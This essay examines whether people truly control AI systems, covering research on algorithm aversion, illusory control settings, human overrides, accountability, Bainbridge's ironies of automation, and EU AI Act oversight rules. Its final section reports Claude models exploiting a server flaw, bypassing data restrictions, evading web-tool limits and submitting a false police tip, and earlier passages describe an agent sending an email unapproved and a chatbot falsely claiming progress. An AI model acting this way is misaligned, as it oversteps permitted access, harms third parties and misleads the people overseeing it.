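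Whether this kind of prediction gives someone control depends on what she can do with it. The engine's opponent can predict that she will lose whatever she plays, so she has no control over the result. Someone who can choose whether the engine or her nephew plays for her team has control over the result, because she knows how each choice would probably turn out. Neither woman can predict the engine's moves. Control requires predicting what would follow from each choice, which someone can do without predicting the system's individual actions.

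But chess is an unusually easy case, because everyone knows the engine's goal and no legal move does harm beyond the board. Yampolskiy objects that most goals in the real world can be reached in countless ways, the great majority of them undesirable. Suppose the manager tells a very capable claims agent to halve the number of successful appeals. He may be right to predict that it will succeed, but it could do so either by deciding claims more accurately or by writing refusal letters so discouraging that claimants give up.

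The manager needs to predict whether any letters will mislead claimants about their right to appeal, and whether an instruction to the agent would prevent it. He can do this without predicting the wording of each letter. Predictions about a whole class of actions can be easier than predictions about each one. Yampolskiy cites work on simple computer models in which researchers could predict large-scale patterns even though they could find the details only by running the model.

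A track record can help the manager estimate how often letters are misleading, within the 3/*n* limit, but a handler can't use it to identify which letter to hold back. If the agent writes so skilfully that reviewers notice only one misleading letter in ten, the manager needs about 30,000 letters with no detected problems, instead of 3,000, to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 is misleading.

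## Does more influence bring more control, or only more trust?

Someone who can predict what an AI system will do still needs influence to control the outcome. But people can misjudge whether they have influence, or use it badly. Suppose the developer adds a slider to the claims handler's screen that sets how strictly the agent treats missing receipts. If the slider works, the handler has influence over the agent's decisions even if she doesn't feel that she does. If the developer forgot to connect it, the handler may still feel in charge and follow the agent's advice more readily as a result. If it works but she moves it the wrong way, the agent will refuse more valid claims. As with the manager's two settings, she gains control over wrongful refusals only if she also knows what each position does.

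People can feel in charge of a system without getting better results from it. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites solid evidence that users of recommender systems are more satisfied when they can control the recommendations, even if these become less accurate. It also points out that such controls don't help people who sense that something is wrong but don't know which control to adjust.

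### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been given one at random. Psychologists took this as evidence of an illusion of control, in which choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win even though every ticket has the same chance.

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to confirm that choosing makes people feel more in control, but ended up doubting it. Langer's tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the ticket they picked, or feared they would regret selling a winner. The researchers ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, participants either picked three numbers from one to six or got three at random, and won 20 cents if a computer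 drew one of their numbers. On a nine-point scale, those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. Where choice did seem to raise people's hopes, it was because some of them already believed that a particular option, such as the middle ticket, was luckier, and chose it.

So people are not easily fooled by a choice they know to be empty, as when a lottery player knows that all six numbers are equally likely. But the user of a software setting often can't tell whether it does anything. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues tested such a setting on 762 American adults browsing a Twitter feed (*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, 2025). Some had a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were but really shuffled them. An earlier experiment had found that a fake slider made people more satisfied with the feed. Hsu and colleagues found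 only a slight increase in satisfaction, and only among people who had used the slider, which suggests that they liked the feed better because they expected the slider to improve it.

Fake controls may also lose their effect once people look for results. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) concludes from users' reactions to a prototype that controls earn lasting trust only if users can see what their changes do and the recommendations are good.

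### Forecasts that people could adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal version 2018) provides the best-known evidence that giving people influence over an algorithm makes them use it. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they have learned that it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. Participants forecast the percentile rank, from 0 to 100, of 20 American high school students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. A statistical model could make the forecasts for them. Participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

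Before they began, most participants had to choose between relying on the model for all 20 forecasts and relying on themselves. The researchers varied what participants who chose the model could do to its forecasts. The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

| What participants could change | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
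|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | not tested |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

People who can move a model's forecast by at most 2 percentiles have very little influence when the model is typically off by 17.5. Yet almost as many participants chose to use the model with that limit as with a limit of 10 percentiles. Those with the 2-percentile limit didn't even use all of it, moving the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

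People who could adjust the model made smaller errors overall, but mainly because more of them used it. In a third experiment, people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles, and people who relied on themselves were off by 24.5. A rough calculation from those figures gives an average error of 21.5 if 47% of people use the model unchanged, and 20.2 if 68% do. If the 68% made every forecast 2 percentiles worse by adjusting it, the average would be 21.6, almost the same as when 47% used the model. Letting people adjust the model could therefore do no harm overall, even if their adjustments didn't improve the forecasts or made them slightly worse.

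The third experiment, with 818 people, also tested how influence affects trust after people have seen the model's errors. In a first round of ten forecasts, some participants could adjust the model's forecasts and others had to accept them unchanged. All of them then learned how accurate their forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts had a higher opinion of the model relative to themselves, and about 30% of them chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of the others. Both groups had the same model, so influence raised trust without making the model more trustworthy. Part of the gap may have another cause, because participants who couldn't adjust the forecasts made none of their own and never learned how wrong they would have been.

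The effect also occurs with human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust those forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. In the same experiment, the share who chose the model's forecasts rose from 46% to 69%. People seem to dislike committing to anyone's imperfect forecasts unless they can adjust them.

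### A replication, and a comparison with explanations

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different task and tested whether an explanation could replace influence. The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from facts such as the temperature and the time of day. Half saw charts of how each fact affected the model's prediction.

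Of the participants who had to take the model's predictions as they were, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The charts made little difference to this choice. The model was chosen by 63.9% of people who saw them and 60.2% of people who didn't. The charts may still help a little, since the researchers calculated that detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed would have taken about 1,300 participants. Participants saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

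In this study, too, influence worked by getting people to use the model. Participants who could change nothing, including those who had turned the model down, were off by 128 bicycles on average. Those with the limit of 50 were off by 110. A third group, which saw every prediction and could change it freely, was off by 100. But the model's own average error was only about 80, so this group would probably have done better by leaving its predictions unchanged. Still, 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had seen its predictions, so some people evidently found and corrected its mistakes.

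### A hiring experiment with settings that did nothing

The influence in these forecasting experiments was small but real. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) compared controls that looked real but changed nothing. Its 181 participants played team leaders with a vacancy to fill. Each read a job profile and three applications, one at a time. After each application, they rated how well the applicant fitted the job, saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system called TalentMatchPro, and gave a final rating. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

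Participants were in one of four groups. The low-control group only received the recommendations. The direct-control group first decided how much factors such as work experience and communication skills should count, and whether the system should also consider extra material such as a photograph or an aptitude test. A third group believed the recommendation came from a colleague who had used the AI. A fourth believed an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations before passing them on.

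The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. Because they made four comparisons, they lowered the threshold for statistical significance from the usual 0.05 to 0.0125.

| Group | Participants | Mean weight of advice | Difference from low control | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low control | 46 | 0.06 | | |
| Direct control | 44 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
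| Colleague used the AI | 47 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.068 |
| Colleague verified the AI | 44 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.011 |

If a participant first rated an applicant at 50 and the AI suggested 70, a weight of 0.06 would move her rating to about 51 and a weight of 0.33 would move it to about 57. All four averages are low, perhaps because participants had already committed to a rating before they saw the advice.

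Only the group with a verifying colleague differed significantly from the low-control group. But its average differed from the direct-control group's by only 0.03, and a direct comparison between the direct-control group and both colleague groups found no significant difference (*p* = 0.904). The results therefore don't show that verification works and direct control doesn't. They are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.64 in the low-control group. The reported test doesn't match a sample of 181 people in four groups, which would give 177 degrees of freedom for error. It has 183, which fits a sample of 187. A small change in the sample probably wouldn't alter the averages much, but the *p*-value for verification is so close to the threshold that it might change whether that result is significant.

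The low-control group had as much influence over the final rating as the other groups, since every participant could ignore the advice. The groups differed only in what they believed about the AI. The priorities that the direct-control group set had no effect on the recommendations, and no colleague had verified anything. Any extra use of the advice therefore came from believing in influence or checking that didn't exist.

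Participants responded reasonably. Advice that an experienced colleague has actually checked is more likely to be good, and a system that follows one's own priorities is more likely to be relevant. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes a similar result from another study, in which people trusted AI-assisted nursing plans significantly more if they read that humans kept control over the decisions. Such statements are a good reason for trust if they are true, but readers usually can't check whether they are.

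To learn whether people were right to use the advice, the researchers would have needed applicants with a known best rating and some recommendations that were wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for such a design. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer despite wrong advice. If direct control raised the first measure without lowering the second, it would have improved calibration. If it also lowered the second, it would have made people more compliant.

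### Whether people's changes improve the results

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, did measure accuracy. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to forecast mathematics scores and let them choose between estimates from a statistical model and from another person. The two sources were equally accurate, and participants knew this. Some participants had to submit the estimates unchanged, while others could adjust them freely.

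People who had to accept the model's estimates chose to use it 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust the estimates raised this to 73%, and raised people's confidence in the forecasts they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100. Those who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them, but their forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

A person in this role should above all catch the worst mistakes, but these participants adjusted only 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust the bad estimates, they also moved them less. They may have been careless, but they may also have lacked the information to do better. They saw the same facts about each student as the model did, and those facts don't distinguish a student who does far better than her profile suggests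 from one who doesn't. They also got no feedback to learn from.

Simple mathematics shows how much a person has to know before her adjustments help. Suppose the claims agent estimates repair costs. Call its error on a claim *e*, meaning the true cost minus the estimate, and the handler's adjustment *a*. The error that remains is *e* − *a*, and the average of its square is

mean of *e*² − 2 × mean of *ea* + mean of *a*².

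The last term is the price of making adjustments at all, and the middle term is the benefit from making them in the right places. Let *E* and *A* be the typical sizes of the errors and the adjustments (the square roots of their mean squares), and let *r* be the correlation between the two, assuming that both average zero. The adjustments reduce the error only if

*r* > *A* / 2*E*.

If the typical error is 200 euros, a handler who typically moves the estimate by 80 euros needs a correlation above 0.2. If she typically moves it by 20 euros, she only needs a correlation above 0.05. The table shows the typical error that remains.

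| How well her adjustments match the agent's errors | She typically moves estimates by 20 euros | She typically moves estimates by 80 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*r* = 0) | 201 | 215 |
| Slightly (*r* = 0.1) | 199 | 208 |
| Well (*r* = 0.5) | 191 | 174 |

Limiting adjustments protects the company from a poorly informed handler, but it also keeps a knowledgeable one from making full use of what they know. This fits the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely. People chose whether to adjust the model, but the researchers randomly assigned which kind of adjustment they were offered, and those offered the limited kind did better.

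For yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of error do equal harm, overrides improve the results only when more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the handler should overturn a refusal whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that it is wrong.

People often fall short of such standards. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, the combinations did significantly worse on average across 370 results from 106 experiments. Combinations were more promising in tasks where people outperformed the AI, and in creating content such as text or images. Someone who is better at a task than the AI is presumably also better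 at noticing when to overrule it. The experiments used systems that are now old, and people will have this advantage in fewer tasks as AI improves.

The timing of an AI's advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. They were always free to overrule the AI, but this did not protect them from its influence.

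Most of these participants were amateurs, but professionals also override algorithms in ways that don't improve results. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024), Kim, Glaeser and colleagues studied a city department that tested algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. The algorithms predicted violations considerably better than the existing method, but inspectors often overrode the rankings, and the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. The inspectors were partly pursuing other goals of the department, so the number of violations they found is an incomplete measure of their overrides, but the researchers found no improvement in outcomes to offset the loss.

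### Regret about an agent's actions

In all these experiments, nothing happened until a person submitted a decision, but an AI agent can act first. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks on a study machine with invented documents. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
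|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, when a person accepts the quality of the agent's work but regrets that it acted without their approval. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review because he might have wanted to add or remove something.

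The researchers think trust dropped because the students couldn't take the email back and another person would read it. A mistake in the assignment would have been more serious, but the agent only gave advice on it, which the students could check before submitting. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate it from other possible causes. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so trust may have dropped partly because the agent did that task less well. All the students did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected the result, and a different agent might have shown them the draft before sending it.

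A preview would have given these students influence over the email while they could still change it. Reading a short email is easy, and someone writing to her own professor may know things the agent doesn't. But a request for approval adds control only if people read what they approve, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. The students wanted to be asked about few of the agent's other actions. If it asked only about actions they couldn't undo, they could give each request more attention.

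### Feeling more capable

People may also feel that AI gives them more influence over their lives, whether or not they have much influence over the AI. In the Google-funded study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. The main participants used chatbots every day. The researchers define agency as people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Many participants felt they had gained agency, for example because they could now write better emails, sort out their thoughts or judge the expertise of a child's clinicians.

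These gains mattered more to them than the chatbots' errors. A business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times that it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, such as leaving a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

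Beacock and colleagues conclude that trust can't explain how people use chatbots, because users think more about how the chatbot makes them feel about their own abilities than about whether it is reliable. This conclusion is hard to assess because the researchers recruited people who were still using chatbots daily, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error. The findings do show that some people keep relying on a system after serious failures, even though they don't claim to trust it.

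If AI really helps someone reach her goals, she has more control in Chin and colleagues' sense. But the interviews recorded what people believed about their lives, and the researchers accept that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. One participant thought AI had helped her career and her pay. That may be true, but nobody could observe how she would have done without it. Others feared they were losing skills. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains, and they may also have the most to lose from bad advice. One participant with little confidence in her own judgement got stuck revising emails over and over because she assumed whatever the chatbot wrote was better.

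### When influence serves control

Influence over an AI system can improve results by making people willing to use a good system, even if they do nothing useful with that influence. This benefit depends entirely on how good the system is. Suppose the claims handler gets the unconnected slider, and it leads her to accept 90% of the agent's right advice instead of 75%, and 80% of its wrong advice instead of 50%. The table shows how many of 100 claims she decides correctly with each of two agents.

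| | Before the slider | With the slider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is right 80 times in 100 | 70 | 76 |
| The agent is right 40 times in 100 | 60 | 48 |

Her increased trust leads to six more right decisions with the better agent and twelve fewer with the worse one. Even with the better agent, she has become worse at telling good advice from bad. She learned nothing from the slider about which agent she had, so the extra trust was unwarranted in both cases and helped with the better agent only by luck. A working slider that she doesn't understand could have the same effect.

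A handler's influence gives her more control when she knows something the system doesn't and can act on it in time. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve forecasts when people have important information the algorithm lacks, though their own participants had no such information. If a handler phones the power company during a storm and learns that the outage records are wrong, she should be able to overturn every refusal that depends on them. For ordinary claims, where she sees only what the system sees, a narrower right to intervene may give better results.

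The insurer can find out which situation it is in by having experts re-decide two random samples of claims, one where she overturned the decision and one where she let it stand. If most of the decisions she overturned were wrong and few of those she let stand were, her influence is improving the results.

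## Who in an organisation holds control, and where trust belongs

In most organisations, different people hold the abilities that make up control over an AI agent, and some of them work for other companies. Even a claims handler whose overrides improve the results holds only part of that control.

| | Comprehension | Prediction | Influence | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent was built, though not the cause of every decision | Results on test cases | The agent itself | Whatever the contract covers |
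| Handler | The reasons the agent gives | Familiar types of claim | One decision at a time | The letters she signs |
| Manager | Very little | Overall error rates | Which claims the agent may settle | Costs and complaints |
| Claimant | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | An appeal | Nothing |

Suppose a storm delays the outage records. The developer knows that late records cause wrongful refusals, the handler can see that the records are late, and the manager can hold the refusals back. Together they can prevent the wrongful refusals, but only if the developer has warned the manager and the handler reports the delay that morning. The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Organisations also need a way to cope when no one person does both.

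### Matching control with accountability

Grote and colleagues argue that people should answer only for outcomes they can control, and that whoever has control should have to answer for how they use it. When one person has control and another is accountable, the person with control may have passed the accountability on. For example, a developer's contract with an insurer might state that the insurer's staff review every decision. The staff then take the blame for faults they can't repair, and the developer has less reason to repair them.

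The theory draws on research about work in general. In one study that Grote and colleagues cite, accountability caused employees less stress when they had more control over their work. Other research found that having to justify decisions reduces people's biases only if they understand those biases. Both findings suggest that accountability without control does little good. But the theory's claims about AI are propositions for others to test, and nobody has yet compared companies where control and accountability match with companies where they don't.

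### From simple tools to systems that keep learning

Who should answer for an AI system depends on its autonomous adaptivity, Grote and colleagues' term for roughly how far a system acts and changes without people directing it. They distinguish three levels.

The low level covers programmed systems and trained systems with few parameters, such as a scoring sheet that weighs eight facts about a claim. Users who can understand the system and make the final decision control the outcomes, so they should answer for them. Developers answer for whether the system works and for giving users the explanations and controls they need. Senior managers must give staff time to look beyond the recommendation and must not punish them for overriding it. A manager who lets claims handlers overturn only three decisions in a hundred has not left them free to override the system, so he should answer for the errors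 that the cap prevents them from correcting.

The medium level covers systems with many parameters, which developers have frozen so that the systems no longer learn from new data. Users have at most partial control over these systems. Developers should answer for the outcomes as well as for the system, since they set the conditions for its use. Freezing compensates for some of the lost control because earlier test results still apply. Managers in the organisation that uses the system must also stop staff from misusing their remaining control, for instance by specifying what the system is for.

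Deep neural networks that keep learning during use are at the high level. Users have no control over them and depend on the system, although they can report what goes wrong. Developers keep partial control through intensive testing, monitoring and an *operating envelope*, a set of limits on what the system may take in or do. For example, a face recognition system trained only on well-lit photographs might make decisions only on well-lit photographs, and a self-driving car's envelope might rule out speeding. Executives should be held accountable if developers can't establish even this much control, perhaps because the executives want to release a system at the limit of what the developers can manage. They will then have a reason to pay for testing and to work with independent oversight bodies.

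An agent built on a large language model falls between the upper two levels. Its developer usually freezes the model between updates, but can't fully explain even the frozen model. The claims also keep changing, so the insurer would still want an envelope. The agent in the earlier example did much worse on water claims than on food claims. Limiting it to food claims would cut its error rate from 10% to 3%, but people would have to handle 200 of every 1,000 claims.

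The high level seems to break the theory's own rule, because someone has to answer for a system that nobody fully controls. The best defence is that executives control whether and where the system is released. This works only if they could realistically have said no. It also sets a demanding standard, because an executive can't excuse a failure by saying that nobody understood the system, when that was a reason not to release it.

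### Would powerful firms accept it?

Grote and colleagues want developers, users and their managers to negotiate these arrangements throughout a system's life. They doubt that one central firm can set the rules alone, because users' data change the system and the developer's changes affect users' work. They prefer decentralised governance, in which the parties agree on the rules together and share enforcement. They also want the parties to negotiate for joint gains instead of each trying to keep control and pass accountability to others.

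One of their examples is a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. Researchers and a public health agency consulted at length and chose a model that everyone involved could understand over a slightly more accurate but much more complex one.

An invented example shows how the insurer and the developer can both gain. Suppose the claims agent misreads a common type of receipt, and the insurer spends 200,000 euros a year on extra checks. The developer could fix the fault for 50,000 euros but has no duty to do so. If the insurer pays the developer 120,000 euros to take responsibility for the fault, the developer gains 70,000 euros after fixing it, and the insurer saves 80,000 euros in the first year.

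If the insurer makes no extra checks, and most claimants whose receipts the agent misreads never appeal, the fault costs the two firms nothing, so they have nothing to gain by fixing it. The claimants lose money, but they aren't part of the negotiation. The weakest part of Grote and colleagues' case for negotiation is that they consider such people's interests only indirectly, by assuming that matching control with accountability will lead to good outcomes for them too.

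They also recognise that powerful parties often get better terms at others' expense. By their account, Tesla frustrated the American road safety regulator's attempts to learn exactly how its Autopilot works, and Uber refuses to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and evaluate the drivers. Similarly, according to research they cite, owners tend to govern application platforms such as Uber and Facebook centrally, while participants are more likely to govern shared infrastructure such as the internet together.

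Grote and colleagues hope that a shared norm of accountability will persuade even large firms, since a firm whose system is easier to predict should face fewer liability claims. They mention that 16 technology companies pledged at a global summit to publish safety frameworks. But publishing a framework doesn't commit a firm to answer to anyone who can penalise it. Firms with market power will probably accept accountability when customers could leave, or a court or regulator could act, if they refused. If so, regulation has to come before many of these negotiations, not just support them.

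### The ironies of automation

Dividing responsibility sensibly doesn't help if the person assigned to supervise a system can't supervise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why people often can't. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

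An operator who takes over from a computer needs skills that fade without practice. She also needs to be more skilled than usual, because something has already gone wrong, and she needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

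Monitoring is also difficult, because experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Requiring them to write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator also faces what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because they have no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

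Her remedies include automatic alarms to catch rare faults. Automated systems should also fail obviously, because an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. If a person has to review the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that person can follow, even if these are less efficient. Operators could also run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

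A claims office could follow this advice by having each handler decide five claims a day before seeing the agent's decision. Ten handlers would keep up their skills and, over 20 working days, produce 1,000 independent decisions to compare with the agent's. The office also has advantages that a chemical plant lacks. A refusal letter can usually wait until the next day, and some checks are much easier than the original work. Finding the clause that excludes a claim may take a while, but confirming that the letter quotes it correctly takes only seconds.

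### Human oversight as a false comfort

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a more political objection. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some call for officials to use their own discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the algorithm, can override it and don't rely on it too much.

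Green argues that people can't reliably do any of this. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Giving officials discretion often fails too. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, but often to detain more people, and were frequently harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

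Green also argues that having a human reviewer can lead people to accept a bad system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from the COMPAS program at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if judges may use scores only for sentences they would have chosen anyway, the scores have no purpose. If the scores are meant to improve sentencing, they must change some sentences, and then their accuracy matters. In his view, the court should have examined the program more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

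Such policies also shift the blame for harm from the agency leaders and vendors who decide what an algorithm does to the official who signs off its output. Grote and colleagues want to prevent this mismatch between control and blame. Green proposes that an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

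Green mentions an evaluation that counts against his view. In Allegheny County, staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors, perhaps because they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked. Manheim and Homewood agree that a person who only ticks a box gives an automated process the appearance of oversight. But they think human review can be effective if designers plan for it and can give a substantive argument that it works.

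Institutional oversight also depends on people, and a review board can approve everything as easily as a tired official can. The board's advantages are that it has time, considers the whole system and can reject it. Public approval suits a welfare office better than an insurer, because an insurer doesn't answer to voters.

These replies do not refute most of Green's argument, which is strongest against organisations that rely on a human reviewer without testing her. The insurer could test its handlers by planting 50 known errors among the agent's decisions over several months and counting how many they catch. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often, just to keep people alert, would destroy their trust in it. The manager should therefore tell the handlers that some of the errors are tests, although this may make them more careful than usual.

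### Radiologists who questioned the AI

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of how radiologists at a large American hospital handled these difficulties. In three departments, radiologists used AI tools to help detect breast cancer, detect lung cancer or judge the age of children's bones, but made the final decisions themselves. The tools often disagreed with their first judgement and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

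Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of questioning the tool and relating its results to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments had the same right to accept or reject the AI's results but didn't build them into their judgements. Grote and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that physicians engaged seriously with a tool only after they had challenged its logic with their own expertise.

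The same three researchers had reported in 2021 that decision-makers at a hospital struggled to verify how accurate such tools were. The decision-makers tried to find out how the developers had established the "ground truth", the answers that counted as correct in training and testing. If a developer treated one expert's reading of each scan as correct, while the hospital confirms diagnoses with a biopsy, a tool could score 95% and still repeat the expert's mistakes.

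Fieldwork of this kind shows how people used the tools, but not whether patients got better diagnoses. To use their influence, the radiologists who engaged with the AI needed expertise of their own and time to question it. An employer that introduces AI to save time may take that time away.

### What employees report

Surveys suggest that many employees don't question AI in this way. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

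The 66% figure isn't by itself evidence of overtrust, because some of that output may not have been worth checking. The mistakes are more worrying, but people also make mistakes without AI, and we can't tell from the survey whether they made more with AI.

An employer's rules can encourage staff to accept an AI agent's decisions. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a machine's output can gain authority from the way an organisation delegates work and writes its rules. If a handler has to justify every override in writing but can accept a decision with one click, she may accept doubtful refusals even if she doesn't think highly of the agent.

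Patnaik, Gnankob and Nanda (2026), in *Governing algorithms, empowering people*, surveyed 290 employees in India whose employers used AI for human resources tasks such as evaluating performance or recommending promotions. Employees who reported more human oversight of the AI trusted it more and felt less stress from technology. Those who trusted the AI more also reported more autonomy at work.

This supports the view that people trust AI more when they know that someone can step in. But Patnaik and colleagues measured what employees perceived, not whether the reviewers corrected any errors. If Green is right that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, some of that trust may be unwarranted. To find out, employers would have to compare the survey answers with the reviewers' record of correcting errors.

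### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Its requirements cover some parts of control more fully than others.

| Part of control | What Article 14 requires developers to make possible |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly |
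| Prediction | Overseers can detect anomalies and unexpected performance, which assumes that they know what to expect |
| Influence | Overseers can decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar |

The article covers influence most fully. It doesn't explicitly require that overseers can predict what will happen if they intervene, though control depends most on this kind of prediction. A handler could have a stop button without knowing whether pressing it holds the day's refusals or sends them out without the final check. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness alone may not protect them. Green cites research in which this bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

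Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This brings the law closer to matching control with accountability, since an employer can't comply by naming a reviewer who isn't allowed to overturn the system's decisions. The Act lists AI for hiring as high-risk, along with AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An agent that settles claims for spoiled food doesn't appear to fit either category.

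Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight will be effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires. Standards bodies have to work out what counts as effective oversight. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its duties on most of the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. A company should check the current dates before assuming the duties already apply to it.

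### A false tip and a late discovery

People can stop an AI system from doing something harmful only if they know it is happening. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

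According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators.

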